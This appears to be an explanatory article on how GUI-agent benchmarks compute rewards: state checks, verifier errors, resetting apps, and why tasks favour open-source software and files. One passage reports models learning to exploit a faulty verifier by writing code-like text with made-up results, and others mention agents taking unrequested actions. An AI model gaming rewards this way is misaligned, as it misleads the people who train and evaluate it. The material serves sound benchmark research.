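# Reward construction in GUI-agent benchmarks: why tasks cluster on open-source applications and files, and how researchers work around it

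## How a benchmark decides whether a GUI agent succeeded

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, looking at the screen and clicking, typing or swiping as a person would. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Every benchmark needs an automatic way to decide whether an agent completed a task. The score for one attempt is called the reward, and the program or model that computes it is called the verifier. Developers use rewards to rank and train agents.

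A verifier is easiest to write when the benchmark can read the application's own data, and this has shaped which software benchmarks include. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) observe in *MobiBench* that most phone benchmarks that run agents in working apps use a small set of open-source or tightly controlled apps. The commercial apps that people use every day are covered much less.

### The loop and the parts of a task

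During an attempt, the benchmark's control program captures the screen and sends the picture to the agent along with the instruction. The agent returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a line of text to type. The control program carries out the action and captures the new screen, and the loop repeats. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional work across several Windows applications, the loop ends when the agent outputs DONE or FAIL or runs out of steps. Some of the tasks are impossible, and an agent earns credit for recognizing them and outputting FAIL.

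The screen shows only part of what an agent's attempt changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, distinguishes the system's underlying state (files, databases, memory, network connections) from the observation the agent receives, typically a screenshot. An application's internal state is the data it holds, visible or not. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a case where the verdict depends on this distinction. A user of the Ubuntu operating system wanted no more notifications. The "Do Not Disturb" switch was off, but the agent's screenshots did not show its setting, so anyone scoring the attempt from them would have had to guess.

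*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, represents each task as a triple (x, e, c). The instruction is x, e is a setup procedure that puts the necessary files and settings in place, and c is a set of success criteria that a program can check. Running e produces the starting state, the agent's attempt changes it into a final state, and the verifier checks the final state against c.

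One of their tasks uses Zotero, a program for organizing references. The instruction x is to create a collection named Papers, one named Vision inside it, and one named Object Detection inside Vision. The setup e supplies a prepared library file. The criteria c include three checks that each collection exists and two checks that Vision is directly under Papers and Object Detection is directly under Vision.

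### The reward as a function

OpenComputer computes its reward from the final state alone, as the number of checks passed divided by the total. If an agent creates all three collections and puts Object Detection inside Vision, but leaves Vision at the top level beside Papers, four of the five checks pass. The reward is 0.8 with partial credit, but 0 with pass/fail scoring, which requires every check to pass.

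Completion rate and average reward can differ widely for the same agent. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of tasks outright and had an average reward of 88.4%, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B completed 7.8% and averaged 31.7%. An average reward of 0.8 could come from ten tasks that are each four-fifths done, or from eight finished tasks and two untouched ones, and the difference would matter to a user. Average reward also depends on how the task designer divided up each task. An agent that made three unconnected Zotero collections would score 0.6, even though the main purpose of the task was to create a hierarchy.

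Partial credit is more informative when tracked over time. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) split each of 165 web tasks into subgoals and computed the share of subgoals verified as complete after every action. That share can fall, for instance when an agent overwrites a field it had filled in correctly. They found that the first actions often brought the largest gains, while later ones more often went to checking, recovery and repeated exploration.

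Scoring the final state leaves the agent free to choose its route. Wei and colleagues could therefore run their checks on an agent that used typed commands instead of the screen, on tasks that allowed it. But this kind of scoring can miss some failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, warn that a final state may look correct even though the agent broke a constraint along the way. To catch that, the reward must depend on the whole attempt, as it does in *WindowsWorld*, and the verifier needs a record of the steps.

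*MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, compares its complete state before and after the agent's run and reports every change the task did not call for. These side effects, such as a message the agent sent without being asked to, would be missed by criteria that cover only the requested outcome.

### False passes and false fails

A verifier gives a false pass when it scores a failed attempt as a success, and a false fail when it scores a successful attempt as a failure. WebArena, a widely used benchmark that runs its own copies of a shop, a forum and several other kinds of site, has produced both. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a false pass on a task that asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the language model that compared the answers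 accepted the agent's figures, which added up to 53. Dong and colleagues found a false fail on a task where the agent had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts.

Suppose an agent truly completes 40 of 100 tasks. A verifier that wrongly fails a quarter of the successes reports 30. If it also wrongly passes 5% of the 60 failures, it adds 3, and the published success rate is 33%. In general, with a true success rate p, a false-pass rate a (the share of failures that pass) and a false-fail rate b (the share of successes that fail):

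measured rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Gupta and Joshi (2026) give an equivalent formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors in language-model training. They note its main consequence, that measured differences between agents shrink to 1 − a − b times their true size, or 0.7 times in the example. A better agent that truly completes 60 tasks would score 47%, so a real gap of 20 points shows up as 14.

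Errors can also cancel out. If a is 10% and b is 15%, the agent that completes 40 of the 100 tasks gets 34 true passes and 6 false ones. Its measured success rate is 40%, which is correct, even though 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. With the same verifier, an agent that completes 90 tasks would score 77.5%. False fails affect the score more as agents improve, because there are more successes to misjudge.

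There is evidence that error rates differ between agents, although the discussion so far assumes they are the same. Gan and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 with a memory aid on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena. The automatic verifier passed 49 tasks when the agent had 15 steps and 43 when it had 25, which made the extra steps look harmful. After people reviewed the failures, the totals were 58 and 57, so verifier errors had caused nearly all of the difference. In the best of the four settings tested, the review raised the count from 51 to 63. The reviewers checked only recorded failures, so any false passes are still in those totals.

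The audit by Dong and colleagues has the same one-sided design. They examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of them wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False fails, in which the agent had succeeded, made up 10.7% of the sample. Another 4.7% were tasks that no agent could have completed, such as one that required a battery reading on a virtual machine without a battery. The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so it is not the b in the formula. For an agent with 40 genuine passes and 60 recorded failures, this share would mean about six missed successes, or roughly one in seven of its true successes.

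### Why a record of correct clicks is not enough

Testing an agent on recorded screens takes much less work than running the software. A person demonstrates each task once while a recorder stores every screen and action. The benchmark later shows an agent the stored screens one at a time and checks whether it picks the recorded action. This test is easy to repeat exactly, but it accepts only the recorded route, and most tasks have several. Someone booking a flight might press a search button, type the destination into a search bar or follow a shortcut to suggested trips.

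Im and colleagues had annotators identify valid actions at each step of 508 tasks in 66 phone apps. They found an average of 2.95 per step, and the average task had about eight steps. If each of eight steps had three valid actions and any combination of them worked, there would be 6,561 correct sequences, but the recording would contain only one. Scoring against a single recorded path understated agents' performance by up to 16.09 percentage points.

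*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reward partially verifiable. An action that matches the recording is valid, but one that doesn't match may be valid or invalid. The score can therefore move in the opposite direction to the agent's ability. Suppose an agent picks the recorded action 30% of the time and some other valid action 60% of the time. After training, it picks the recorded action 50% of the time and other valid ones 10% of the time. Its match rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but its share of valid actions has fallen from 90% to 60%.

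*MobiBench* partly fixes the method by storing all the valid actions that annotators could find at each step. Its verdicts agree with human evaluators 94.72% of the time, which is a good result for short phone tasks. But the test still moves on to the next recorded screen whichever valid action the agent chose, so the agent never faces the consequences of its choices, and there is no final state to inspect. It is also hard to see how annotators could list the valid actions for open-ended work, such as laying out a report.

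### Scoring once and scoring many thousands of times

A benchmark may need only one attempt at each task, and people can recheck doubtful verdicts, as Gan's team did. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent practices and a training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward, places much heavier demands on scoring. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had their agents attempt each task several times from the same starting state and compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that group. Pass/fail scoring may give every attempt at a hard task a zero, which is one reason to want partial credit in training.

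The *CUA-Gym* training set had 10,858 tasks, and Hu and colleagues put a single step in a real interface at 0.5 to 2 seconds. At one second per step, making eight attempts of fifty steps at every task would occupy a single machine for about fifty days, so developers run many copies of the software in parallel. Hosting them need not be expensive, since *OSGym* (2025) reports costs as low as $0.23 a day for each copy of an operating system. The verifier adds to the cost because it runs after every attempt, and a strong AI model in that role can be too expensive.

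Each copy of the software and its data must also be reset to a known starting point before the next attempt. Otherwise, an agent may find the shopping cart already full. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, notes that changes left by earlier runs in WebArena can affect the outcome of later tasks. Parallel attempts must not interfere with each other's data either, so each one usually gets a complete copy of the running software. In *CUA-Sandbox*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead shared the running programs between attempts and separated only the data that can change. They ran up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same time.

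Reset is one part of reproducibility, which means that the same task, run again later or elsewhere, starts from the same state and is scored in the same way. Benchmarks can lose reproducibility for ordinary reasons. The evaluation in *Web$hell* (2026) covered 789 of the 812 tasks in a corrected version of WebArena, because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed. Yan and colleagues present their scores as comparable to or better than those from the conventional setup, but on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, the model Muse-Glimmer-30B's score rose from 24.4% to 34.4% when only the system hosting the software changed. The other pairs of scores differed by less than four points.

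Training also changes which verifier errors matter, because an agent in training can adapt to the verifier's mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic and planted errors in the verifier. When the verifier failed correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a clean verifier, but took longer to get there. When it passed any answer containing the word "python", one model began writing code-like text with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. The share of false passes at the start of training did not predict the damage. The tasks were short sums with no interface, so the effects may differ in size for GUI agents. But the mechanism requires only a false pass that the agent can learn to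 trigger, and an agent clicking through software has many chances to find one.

### The families of verifier

Verifiers differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. A programmatic state check, such as those OpenComputer uses, is code that compares internal state or saved files with what the task requires. Execution-pattern matching applies hand-written rules about which screens, interface elements or actions must appear during an attempt. A model judge is an AI model that decides whether the agent succeeded from screenshots, action logs or other evidence. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) cautions that a plausible final screenshot does not establish that the task is complete. In active verification, the verifier operates or queries the software after the attempt to gather more evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) treats this as a remedy for what recordings leave out.

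Benchmarks often can't access the data in commercial software, so their builders have to decide what to run as well as how to score it. Some test agents on the live service and score them using whatever evidence it exposes. Others build a mock version of the product by hand, so that the benchmark controls the data. Coding models can now write mock applications too, and Wang and colleagues used such models to produce 94 applications.

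## Why closed and changing applications are hard to score

Benchmarks that prioritize reproducibility often use only open-source applications or tasks that produce a file, because a reliable reward is hard to build for anything else. *ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026; first version titled *SimuWoB*) gives this explanation, citing the difficulty of checking that a task is complete when the evidence is inside the application and of resetting the software afterward. The explanation supports the paper's own method, which is to have coding models write imitation apps, but researchers who test agents on real commercial apps report the same obstacles.

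Two small tasks illustrate the obstacles. In one, an agent deletes a note called "Groceries" from Markor, an open-source Android app that saves notes as files on the phone. In the other, it cancels a hotel booking for Friday in a commercial travel app. Each task would take a person a few taps and removes one item from a list.

### Reading the result

Markor is one of the 20 apps in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. *AndroidWorld* scores most tasks through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives a computer access to a phone's files, app databases and settings. A verifier can score the note task by checking the notes folder. If the "Groceries" file is gone and the other notes are still there, the agent succeeded, whatever the screen shows.

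The booking is a record in a database on the travel company's servers, which the verifier cannot open, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. It can check the last screen, which may show a cancellation message, and it may also get the UI tree, the structured list of screen elements that the operating system exposes to programs. The phone may store a copy of the booking, and there may be a confirmation email if the benchmark controls the mailbox. But the screen might show only that the company received a request, and the stored copy might be out of date. If the account holds two bookings for Friday and the agent cancels the wrong one, the confirmation screen could still look correct.

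*MobileGym* calls this kind of state unreadable, and gives account balances and orders as examples of data that is hard to read through the Debug Bridge or the UI tree. In *AndroidDaily*, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with 94 closed-source apps. They concluded that they could not use checks like those in *AndroidWorld*, because they had no access to server databases, complete UI trees or the servers' replies to the app.

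### Setting the starting point and copying it

A verifier also requires a known starting state. Before every task, *AndroidWorld* sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023 and loads the data the task needs, and it cleans up afterward. For the note task, loading the data means writing a few files.

For the booking task, someone has to reserve a real room on a real account, and reserve another after every successful attempt. A commercial app's data is typically split between private storage, temporary copies and remote servers, so a benchmark has no single place to write in a booking. *MobileGym* calls such state unwritable.

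*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly works around this for 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on real phones by having an agent undo what the tested agent did. For example, after a task that turns on "senior mode" in the shopping app Pinduoduo, the resetting agent follows detailed instructions for turning it off. Each round of testing ends with 255 of these resets. More than 90% succeed, so up to 25 can fail and leave changes that affect the next round.

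The method suits settings and search histories, but Wu and colleagues class tasks that involve a server or an irreversible action as infeasible to reset. For these tasks, they loosen the success condition. A daily sign-in task passes if the agent taps the sign-in button or if the page shows "Signed in today". This prevents a false failure on the second run of the day, but it also lets an agent pass that run just by opening the page. Reset and reward are separate problems in principle, but here the lack of a reset makes the reward less informative.

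Training that compares a group of attempts, as in *CUA-Gym*, also needs copies of the starting state. *MobileGym* used groups of eight. Eight copies of an emulator, a virtual phone running on a computer, each have their own Markor folder. But if all eight are logged in to the same travel account, they share one booking, and the first agent to cancel it changes the task for the other seven. Eight accounts with matching bookings would solve this, but researchers would have to set up and maintain them all. *MobileGym* calls live apps unforkable because a snapshot of the phone does not copy the server.

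### Actions that cannot be undone

A benchmark can restore a note file that an agent deletes by mistake, but it often can't undo actions on a live service. Cancelling a real booking may forfeit money, and the room may be unavailable or more expensive a minute later. Other everyday tasks send messages to real people, transfer money or permanently change an account.

Benchmarks on real apps therefore tend to end tasks early. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to arrange a courier in Amap, a maps app. It fills in two addresses, two names and two phone numbers, checks the price, and must stop on the page before the order is submitted. This still tests a lot of careful form-filling. If the booking task ended at the same point, it would test very little, because the agent would only have to find the cancel button.

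When a task is meant to stop early, the verifier must also check that the agent went no further. Sui and colleagues point out that an agent asked only to preview a payment has failed if it pays, even though the result looks like a completed purchase.

*MobileGym* selected 67 simulated tasks to repeat on a real phone, then dropped eight (12%) because they involved irreversible operations or account state that could not be reproduced. It chose the 67 to study the effects of training, so the share of affected tasks may be quite different for phone use in general.

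### Changing content and goals with several valid outcomes

Commercial apps also change without any action by the agent. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows cases where the same task produced different search suggestions or a different shopping-cart state at different times or on different devices. The paper attributes these differences to recommendation systems, advertisements, account state and the way pages load.

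This makes comparisons between agents unfair even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation until Wednesday. An agent tested on Tuesday sees a simple button, while one tested on Thursday has a harder task because it sees a warning about a fee and has to decide whether the user would want to pay it. By contrast, Markor's notes stay the same until the agent or the benchmark changes them.

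Sometimes the correct answer changes too. Liu and colleagues tried 20 tasks in real apps. One was to browse the first ten posts recommended on RedNote, a social network, and report the author, likes and comments of the most-liked post. An answer key written in advance couldn't work because the feed varies with the account and the hour. The researchers assessed these results by hand.

Benchmarks built mainly on open-source software can also depend on data that changes. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and estimated that about 10% of its tasks rely on live data from the internet.

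Many goals also have more than one valid outcome. *AndroidDaily* includes requests as loose as "play something funny", and Sui and colleagues note that a task may have several reasonable stopping points as well as several routes. They list this among the reasons that automatic scoring is hard in closed-source apps, but the problem has little to do with closed source. Epoch AI found it in OSWorld tasks where the verifier could read everything it needed:

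- One task asked for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th" of the next month. The verifier also required noon as the time on both days, so it would fail an agent that chose any other hour.
- Another asked the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. The verifier accepted any lower figure, even an unusable 10%.

The difficulty here was deciding which outcomes should count. The same difficulty can arise in the note task. If an app moves deleted notes to a trash folder, the task designer has to decide whether a note in the trash counts as deleted, even though readable state makes either rule easy to write and to correct later.

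### Obstacles that come before scoring

Much commercial software is missing from benchmarks for reasons unrelated to rewards. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used a language model with web search to catalog about 16,600 programs that people use in US occupations, then filtered for those that could run in an isolated test environment. A program had to work without an online account, be free to use without license restrictions, have a graphical interface and need no hardware that the researchers couldn't simulate. About 3,400 programs, or one in five, passed.

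None of those four conditions concerns scoring, so a benchmark that needs to host its own software would have to exclude the other four-fifths even if it had a perfect verifier. When a program failed the test, Aggarwal and colleagues substituted the closest one in the same category that passed. A replacement that is a working open-source program is called a surrogate application.

Problems with account access can keep software out of evaluations even when it would be easy to score. OSWorld has eight tasks involving Google Drive, a closed commercial service. A verifier can check the outcome by listing and reading the files in a Drive account through Google's public API. But Epoch AI reports that most evaluations leave these tasks out because of technical difficulties with Google accounts.

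Rawles and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing apps that need no login and can store their data on the phone. Wu and colleagues could include apps that require logins because they used real phones, whereas some everyday apps restrict use on emulators, according to *MobileGym*. Agents on real phones still face interruptions, including the login pages and captchas that Wu and colleagues describe. Services use captchas to keep out automated visitors, so a service that detects a GUI agent may block the attempt before there is anything to score.

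The travel app has nearly all of these problems, so the difficulty of constructing rewards is only part of why benchmarks leave it out. Better verifiers would not give researchers accounts or licenses, and a company that provided a test account might still keep its booking database private.

### Why readable state matters more than open source

Open-source applications are common in benchmarks partly because their state is usually easy to inspect, but closed applications can be easy to inspect too. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld includes two applications that are not open source, Chrome and the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). They are weak examples of closed software because both are built largely from open-source code, but a verifier does not need that code. One OSWorld task asks the agent to install a VS Code extension from a file, and a program can check the result by listing the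 installed extensions.

AndroidEnv, an earlier platform, obtained rewards by having researchers modify an app's source code so that it logged the relevant events. *AndroidWorld* instead inspects files and databases from outside the app. Rawles and colleagues present this as a way to build tasks for apps whose source code is unavailable. Many apps store data in the same kind of database, so one check can serve several of them. Rawles and colleagues say they chose apps from F-Droid, an open-source repository, because it let them select and distribute exact versions, so open source helped them with reproducibility rather than with checking results.

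Open-source code is not always enough to make an app easy to score either. Telegram publishes the code of its phone app but not of its servers, where ordinary chats are stored, and reading the app's code would not give a verifier access to those servers. Liu and colleagues imitated several apps, including Telegram, Gmail, Reddit and Spotify.

*Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (2026) similarly treats access to source code, coverage of programming interfaces and access to documentation as separate properties of graphics programs, and notes that closed-source software may have documented interfaces. Graders can also read the state of commercial business software through such interfaces. WorkArena, a benchmark of 29 tasks in an enterprise product, bases its rewards on state stored in the cloud, according to Rawles and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks.

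The diagnosis in *ScaleWoB* would therefore be more accurate with "inspectable" in place of "open-source". Liu and colleagues come close to this in their discussion of earlier work, which refers to "accessible internal state" and gives open-source apps, synthetic websites and file-based tasks as examples.

Whether a verifier can inspect an application's state can also depend on the task. In a commercial photo editor, exporting a picture leaves a file that the verifier can open, while changing the subscription alters a record on the company's servers that it can't read. This explains why tasks cluster on files as well as open-source applications, because code can check a file even when the application that produced it is closed.

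Tasks in closed-source apps can still be scored using other evidence. *AndroidDaily* has 350 tasks in its 94 closed-source apps and uses a model judge that follows written guidelines for each task. The judge agreed with human evaluators 87.37% of the time, so about one verdict in eight differed from a person's.

### What the benchmarks cover

Liu and colleagues measured coverage using the 33 app categories in the Google Play store. Their 63 imitation apps span 20 categories, or 61%. By their count, three earlier phone benchmarks, AndroidWorld, AndroidLab and MobileWorld, each cover only around 30%, mostly in communication and tools.

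Part of that gap comes from the benchmarks' size. AndroidLab has nine apps, so it could cover at most nine categories (27%). The measure also counts a category as fully covered if a benchmark includes one app from it, and ignores how much time people spend in each category. It is reasonable evidence that the earlier benchmarks are narrow, but a poor estimate of how much everyday phone use any of them represents.

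*MobileGym* compares the same three benchmarks with *MobileBench-OL* and with its own simulated phone:

| Benchmark | Kind of apps | Apps and tasks | Verification | Restoring state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | System and open-source | 20 apps, 116 task templates | Code that inspects the device | Snapshot of app data |
| AndroidLab | System and open-source | 9 apps, 138 tasks | UI-tree rules and a language model | Snapshot of the emulator |
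| MobileWorld | System and surrogate | 20 apps, 201 tasks | Database queries and hooks in the software | Snapshot of the emulator |
| MobileBench-OL | Real everyday apps | 80 apps, 1,080 tasks | Rules about interface elements | No snapshot |
| MobileGym | Simulated everyday apps and system apps | 28 apps, 416 task templates | Code that inspects the simulated state | Snapshot of the full state |

The task counts are not directly comparable, because a template can generate many versions of a task. The other columns fit the diagnosis well. The only benchmark with real everyday apps is also the only one that cannot restore a snapshot, and its verifier relies on the interface. The other four, which can restore their state, use system apps, open-source apps, surrogates or imitations.

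Feng and colleagues' comparison of seven phone benchmarks shows the same pattern. They credit only two with both third-party apps and reproducible tests: *AndroidWorld*, whose third-party apps are open-source, and their own, whose apps are simulated. They do not credit SPA-Bench or LlamaTouch, which also use third-party apps, with reproducibility. Both comparisons come from researchers who present a simulator as the solution, though it is easy to check which apps each benchmark runs.

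It is less clear how much the narrow coverage matters. Epoch AI acknowledges that Windows and Microsoft Office are far more widely used than the Linux applications in OSWorld, but suspects this is not a big problem, since skills carry over somewhat between operating systems. If developers train mainly on popular software, OSWorld may even understate what their models can do. Rawles and colleagues say that open-source phone apps can be harder to operate than popular ones, which tend to have more polished interfaces and more shortcuts.

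For these reasons, I wouldn't worry much about a benchmark that uses LibreOffice in place of Microsoft Office, since people do much the same work in both. The reasons are weaker for bookings, payments and personalized feeds. For example, an agent that reliably deletes notes can find and remove an item, but it hasn't been tested on deciding whether to accept a cancellation fee.

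## Checking internal state and saved files

In a programmatic state check, the verifier fetches the file, setting or database row that the task should have changed and compares it with the required result. The comparison may take only a few lines of code, but deciding what to fetch and which results to accept is harder.

### One text message, from setup to cleanup

Rawles and colleagues outline the code for an *AndroidWorld* task in which the agent sends a text message with the app Simple SMS Messenger. A program generates a random phone number and message, such as 5550142 and "Meeting moved to noon", and inserts them into the instruction. The setup code then empties the phone's message database before the agent starts.

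When the agent stops, the verifier reads the messages in a database file on the phone, mmssms.db, and looks for one with the right number and text. The outline does this in Python. An equivalent query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sms
WHERE address = '5550142'
  AND body = 'Meeting moved to noon';
```

If the count is one or more, the agent has succeeded. The cleanup code then empties the database again.

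Checking the database for a sent message works only if the setup removes any matching message left by an earlier attempt. Otherwise, an agent that did nothing would pass. The check also ignores side effects, so an agent that texted the wrong person before the right one would pass too.

The database is part of Android rather than Simple SMS Messenger, so the same check would work for any texting app that uses it, but not for WhatsApp, which stores its messages elsewhere.

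### What the other *AndroidWorld* checks read

Deletion tasks need more preparation. If the task is to delete the events on a certain day, the setup code first adds those events to the calendar, along with others that the agent should leave alone. Without the extra events, no check could distinguish deleting the right events from emptying the calendar.

Rawles and colleagues label each of their 116 tasks with a validation method. The labels add up as follows:

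| What the verifier uses | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Database query | 50 |
| File system | 24 |
| Text match, mostly on the agent's answer to a question | 20 |
| Android's system interface, for settings such as Wi-Fi | 14 |
| Elements on the screen | 7 |
| File system and database query together | 1 |

The rewards for 89 tasks (77%) depend on files, databases or system settings. In the combined task, the agent must write a note and then text its contents to someone. The reward averages a file check and a message check, so an agent that only writes the note gets 0.5.

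When the agent has to answer a question, the instruction often specifies the answer's format, such as a single integer or a comma-separated list of titles. MobileWorld, a later phone benchmark, has a similar rule for a task in which the agent texts two travel dates to a contact. The message must contain only the dates, in MM/DD/YYYY format, separated by a comma. These rules make an exact comparison possible, but few people would write such a request to an assistant.

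Because the program generates new names, dates and amounts for each run, the verifier has to compute the correct result from those values instead of using a fixed answer key. Varying the values lets researchers measure how much luck affects a score. With three different sets of random values, the same agent completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. In one expense-tracking task, the agent succeeded when the category it needed was already visible and failed when it had to scroll sideways to find it.

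Even with full access to the phone, writing reliable tasks took several rounds of correction. Six volunteers with programming experience rated the tasks and looked for bugs, and the team fixed more than 30. Rawles and colleagues also ran the benchmark on an older version of Android with a different phone model. The agent scored 28.4% there, within the range that random values alone had produced. This is some evidence that the checks do not depend on one phone setup.

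### Why a saved document is easy to score

OSWorld, which a group at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, uses state checks on an Ubuntu Linux desktop. The original release had 369 tasks and 134 evaluation functions. Tasks can share a function, so two very different spreadsheet tasks can use the same code to compare spreadsheets.

In one task that Epoch AI describes, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The spreadsheet is already open in LibreOffice Calc when the agent starts. After the agent saves the file, a verifier can copy it off the virtual machine and compare its cells with those in a correct reference file.

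Saved documents suit this method because they hold the whole result in one place and stay the same after the agent stops. Common office formats are well documented, so a program can read them without opening the application that produced them. Resetting the task only requires a fresh copy of the original file. If someone later finds a mistake in the verifier, researchers who kept the agents' files can rescore them without rerunning any agents.

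A file can also contain evidence that the screen does not show. OpenComputer (Wei et al.) includes a task on calculating sales commissions at 5%, 8% or 10%, depending on monthly sales. The instruction calls for a formula, and the verifier checks both that the cell contains one and that it gives the right rate. If an agent typed in the rates by hand, the sheet would look identical, but the rates would not update when the sales figures changed.

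An agent may edit a document correctly but not save it, which leaves the old version on the disk. OpenComputer's control program therefore attempts a final save in applications where this matters. This prevents some correct edits from being marked as failures, but it also hides a real mistake when the user asked the agent to save the file and it didn't.

### Files reward any route, including scripts

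Since the verifier reads only the file, the agent can produce that file without using the application's interface. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks require only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that in another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. Epoch AI also observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing spreadsheet-editing packages to extract contact details from documents.

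If an agent can fill in a spreadsheet with a script instead of using the GUI, a higher score may reflect better scripting. This is a weakness in a benchmark of GUI agents, even if the user of an assistant may not care how the spreadsheet was filled in. The shortcut could affect nearly half of OSWorld, but Epoch AI did not measure how often agents take it.

However, scripting does not always complete more tasks than using the screen. On 343 OpenComputer tasks that suit both approaches, Wei and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% through the screen and 67.2% through typed commands. The commands were faster, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 622 seconds through the screen.

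Files suit training for the same reasons they are easy to score. A program can generate thousands of different spreadsheets, write an exercise for each, and produce the matching check, all without an account on any service. EvoCUA, a family of computer-use agents from early 2026, was trained on synthetic tasks with executable checks. Its smaller version, EvoCUA-8B, reportedly scores 46.1% on OSWorld but completed only 10.9% of the OpenComputer tasks.

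### The same method on six platforms

State checks now extend well beyond Linux and Android. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses them for 300 tasks across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, including some that involve both a desktop and a phone. Its verifiers read office documents, application databases and other stored data after the agent stops. As in OpenComputer, they score only the final state.

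Much of the engineering goes into resetting each platform. The benchmark restores Ubuntu from a virtual machine snapshot and Windows from a clean copy of its virtual disk, and it starts macOS and iOS from fresh clones. On Android, it resets apps and device settings through the Android Debug Bridge. Running the whole benchmark also requires Apple hardware and Windows activation.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Three leading models beat the human success rate on Linux, but the best result on iOS was 41.7%, 33.5 points below the human rate. Most earlier desktop benchmarks use Linux, so their scores may overstate how well agents use computers in general.

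Commercial services remained a problem even when researchers could read a platform's files. Shen and colleagues wrote the applications used in 180 of the 300 tasks, often because the real product depends on accounts, payments or unstable outside services.

### Surrogates for commercial services

Researchers who run their own server can read records that a commercial service would keep private. WebArena's shop runs on Magento, an open-source e-commerce program, and stands in for Amazon or another large retailer. WebArena also includes GitLab, which many companies use to manage software projects, so in that case the agent works in a real product.

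MobileWorld applies the idea to phones. For example, it uses Mattermost, an open-source workplace chat program, in place of Slack. After an agent posts a message, a verifier can query the server's database for the text, the channel and the sender.

Researchers who control a benchmark's server can still compute rewards without reading its database. Rawles and colleagues, for example, list WebArena's reward method as matching URLs and text. That may be enough to check an answer about an order or whether the agent opened a particular page. WebArena's researchers could still add checks of the underlying data later, because they have access to it.

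A surrogate keeps much of the difficulty of real software. It has menus and settings that no benchmark designer planned, it enforces its own rules about what users may do, and people might use the same program at work. This is an advantage over a mock application, which may contain only the features its builders thought the tasks would need.

An open-source substitute lacks details specific to the commercial product. In the earlier hotel booking example, an open-source reservation program could store a booking, display it to the agent and record the cancellation. It would not contain the travel company's refund terms, loyalty discounts or offers to change the date instead. Researchers could write their own refund terms, but the company's real policy might be longer and harder to find.

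The choice of surrogate also affects how closely the layout matches the original. Rawles and colleagues included Simple Calendar Pro, which has relatively few downloads, partly because its interface resembles Google Calendar's. This makes it more plausible that the skill carries over, but the resemblance is limited to the interface, while sharing a calendar with colleagues or accepting an invitation from another company depends on a service behind the app.

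### Writing checks for 33 applications

People wrote the checks in the examples so far. For OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues had AI agents write them, starting with a separate verifier program for each of the 33 applications. Each program has commands, called endpoints, each of which inspects one aspect of the application and returns the answer in a structured form. On average, each application has 17.7 endpoints and each task combines 6.9 checks.

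The verifiers get their information through several channels:

- **Browser debugging:** Browsers have an interface for developers that lets another program read their open pages and other state.
- **D-Bus:** Linux programs use this message system to communicate, so a verifier can send a running application a query and read its reply.
- **UNO:** This is LibreOffice's programming interface. It gives access to a document's contents and formatting while the document is open.
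- **SQLite:** Many applications store settings, history or a library in this kind of small database file.
- **Saved files:** The verifier can read documents, images or project files directly.

Some endpoints use the accessibility data that the desktop exposes about its windows and controls. The agent writing the verifier is supposed to choose the most reliable channel available for each kind of state.

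One of the applications, Obsidian, is a closed-source note-taking program that keeps its notes as ordinary text files. One OpenComputer task asks for four recipes in a particular folder structure, with links between them and an index. The verifier can check the folders, links and tags, and confirm that there are exactly five notes, which would catch a stray duplicate.

Wei and colleagues tried to avoid choosing only tasks that were already easy to check. A model first proposed realistic user goals without using the list of endpoints. If a goal required information that the application stored but no endpoint returned, the writing agent added an endpoint. They kept 1,000 tasks and left out only 17 that would have needed visual judgment, but earlier filtering also favored tasks whose starting files a program could generate.

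### Tests and repairs

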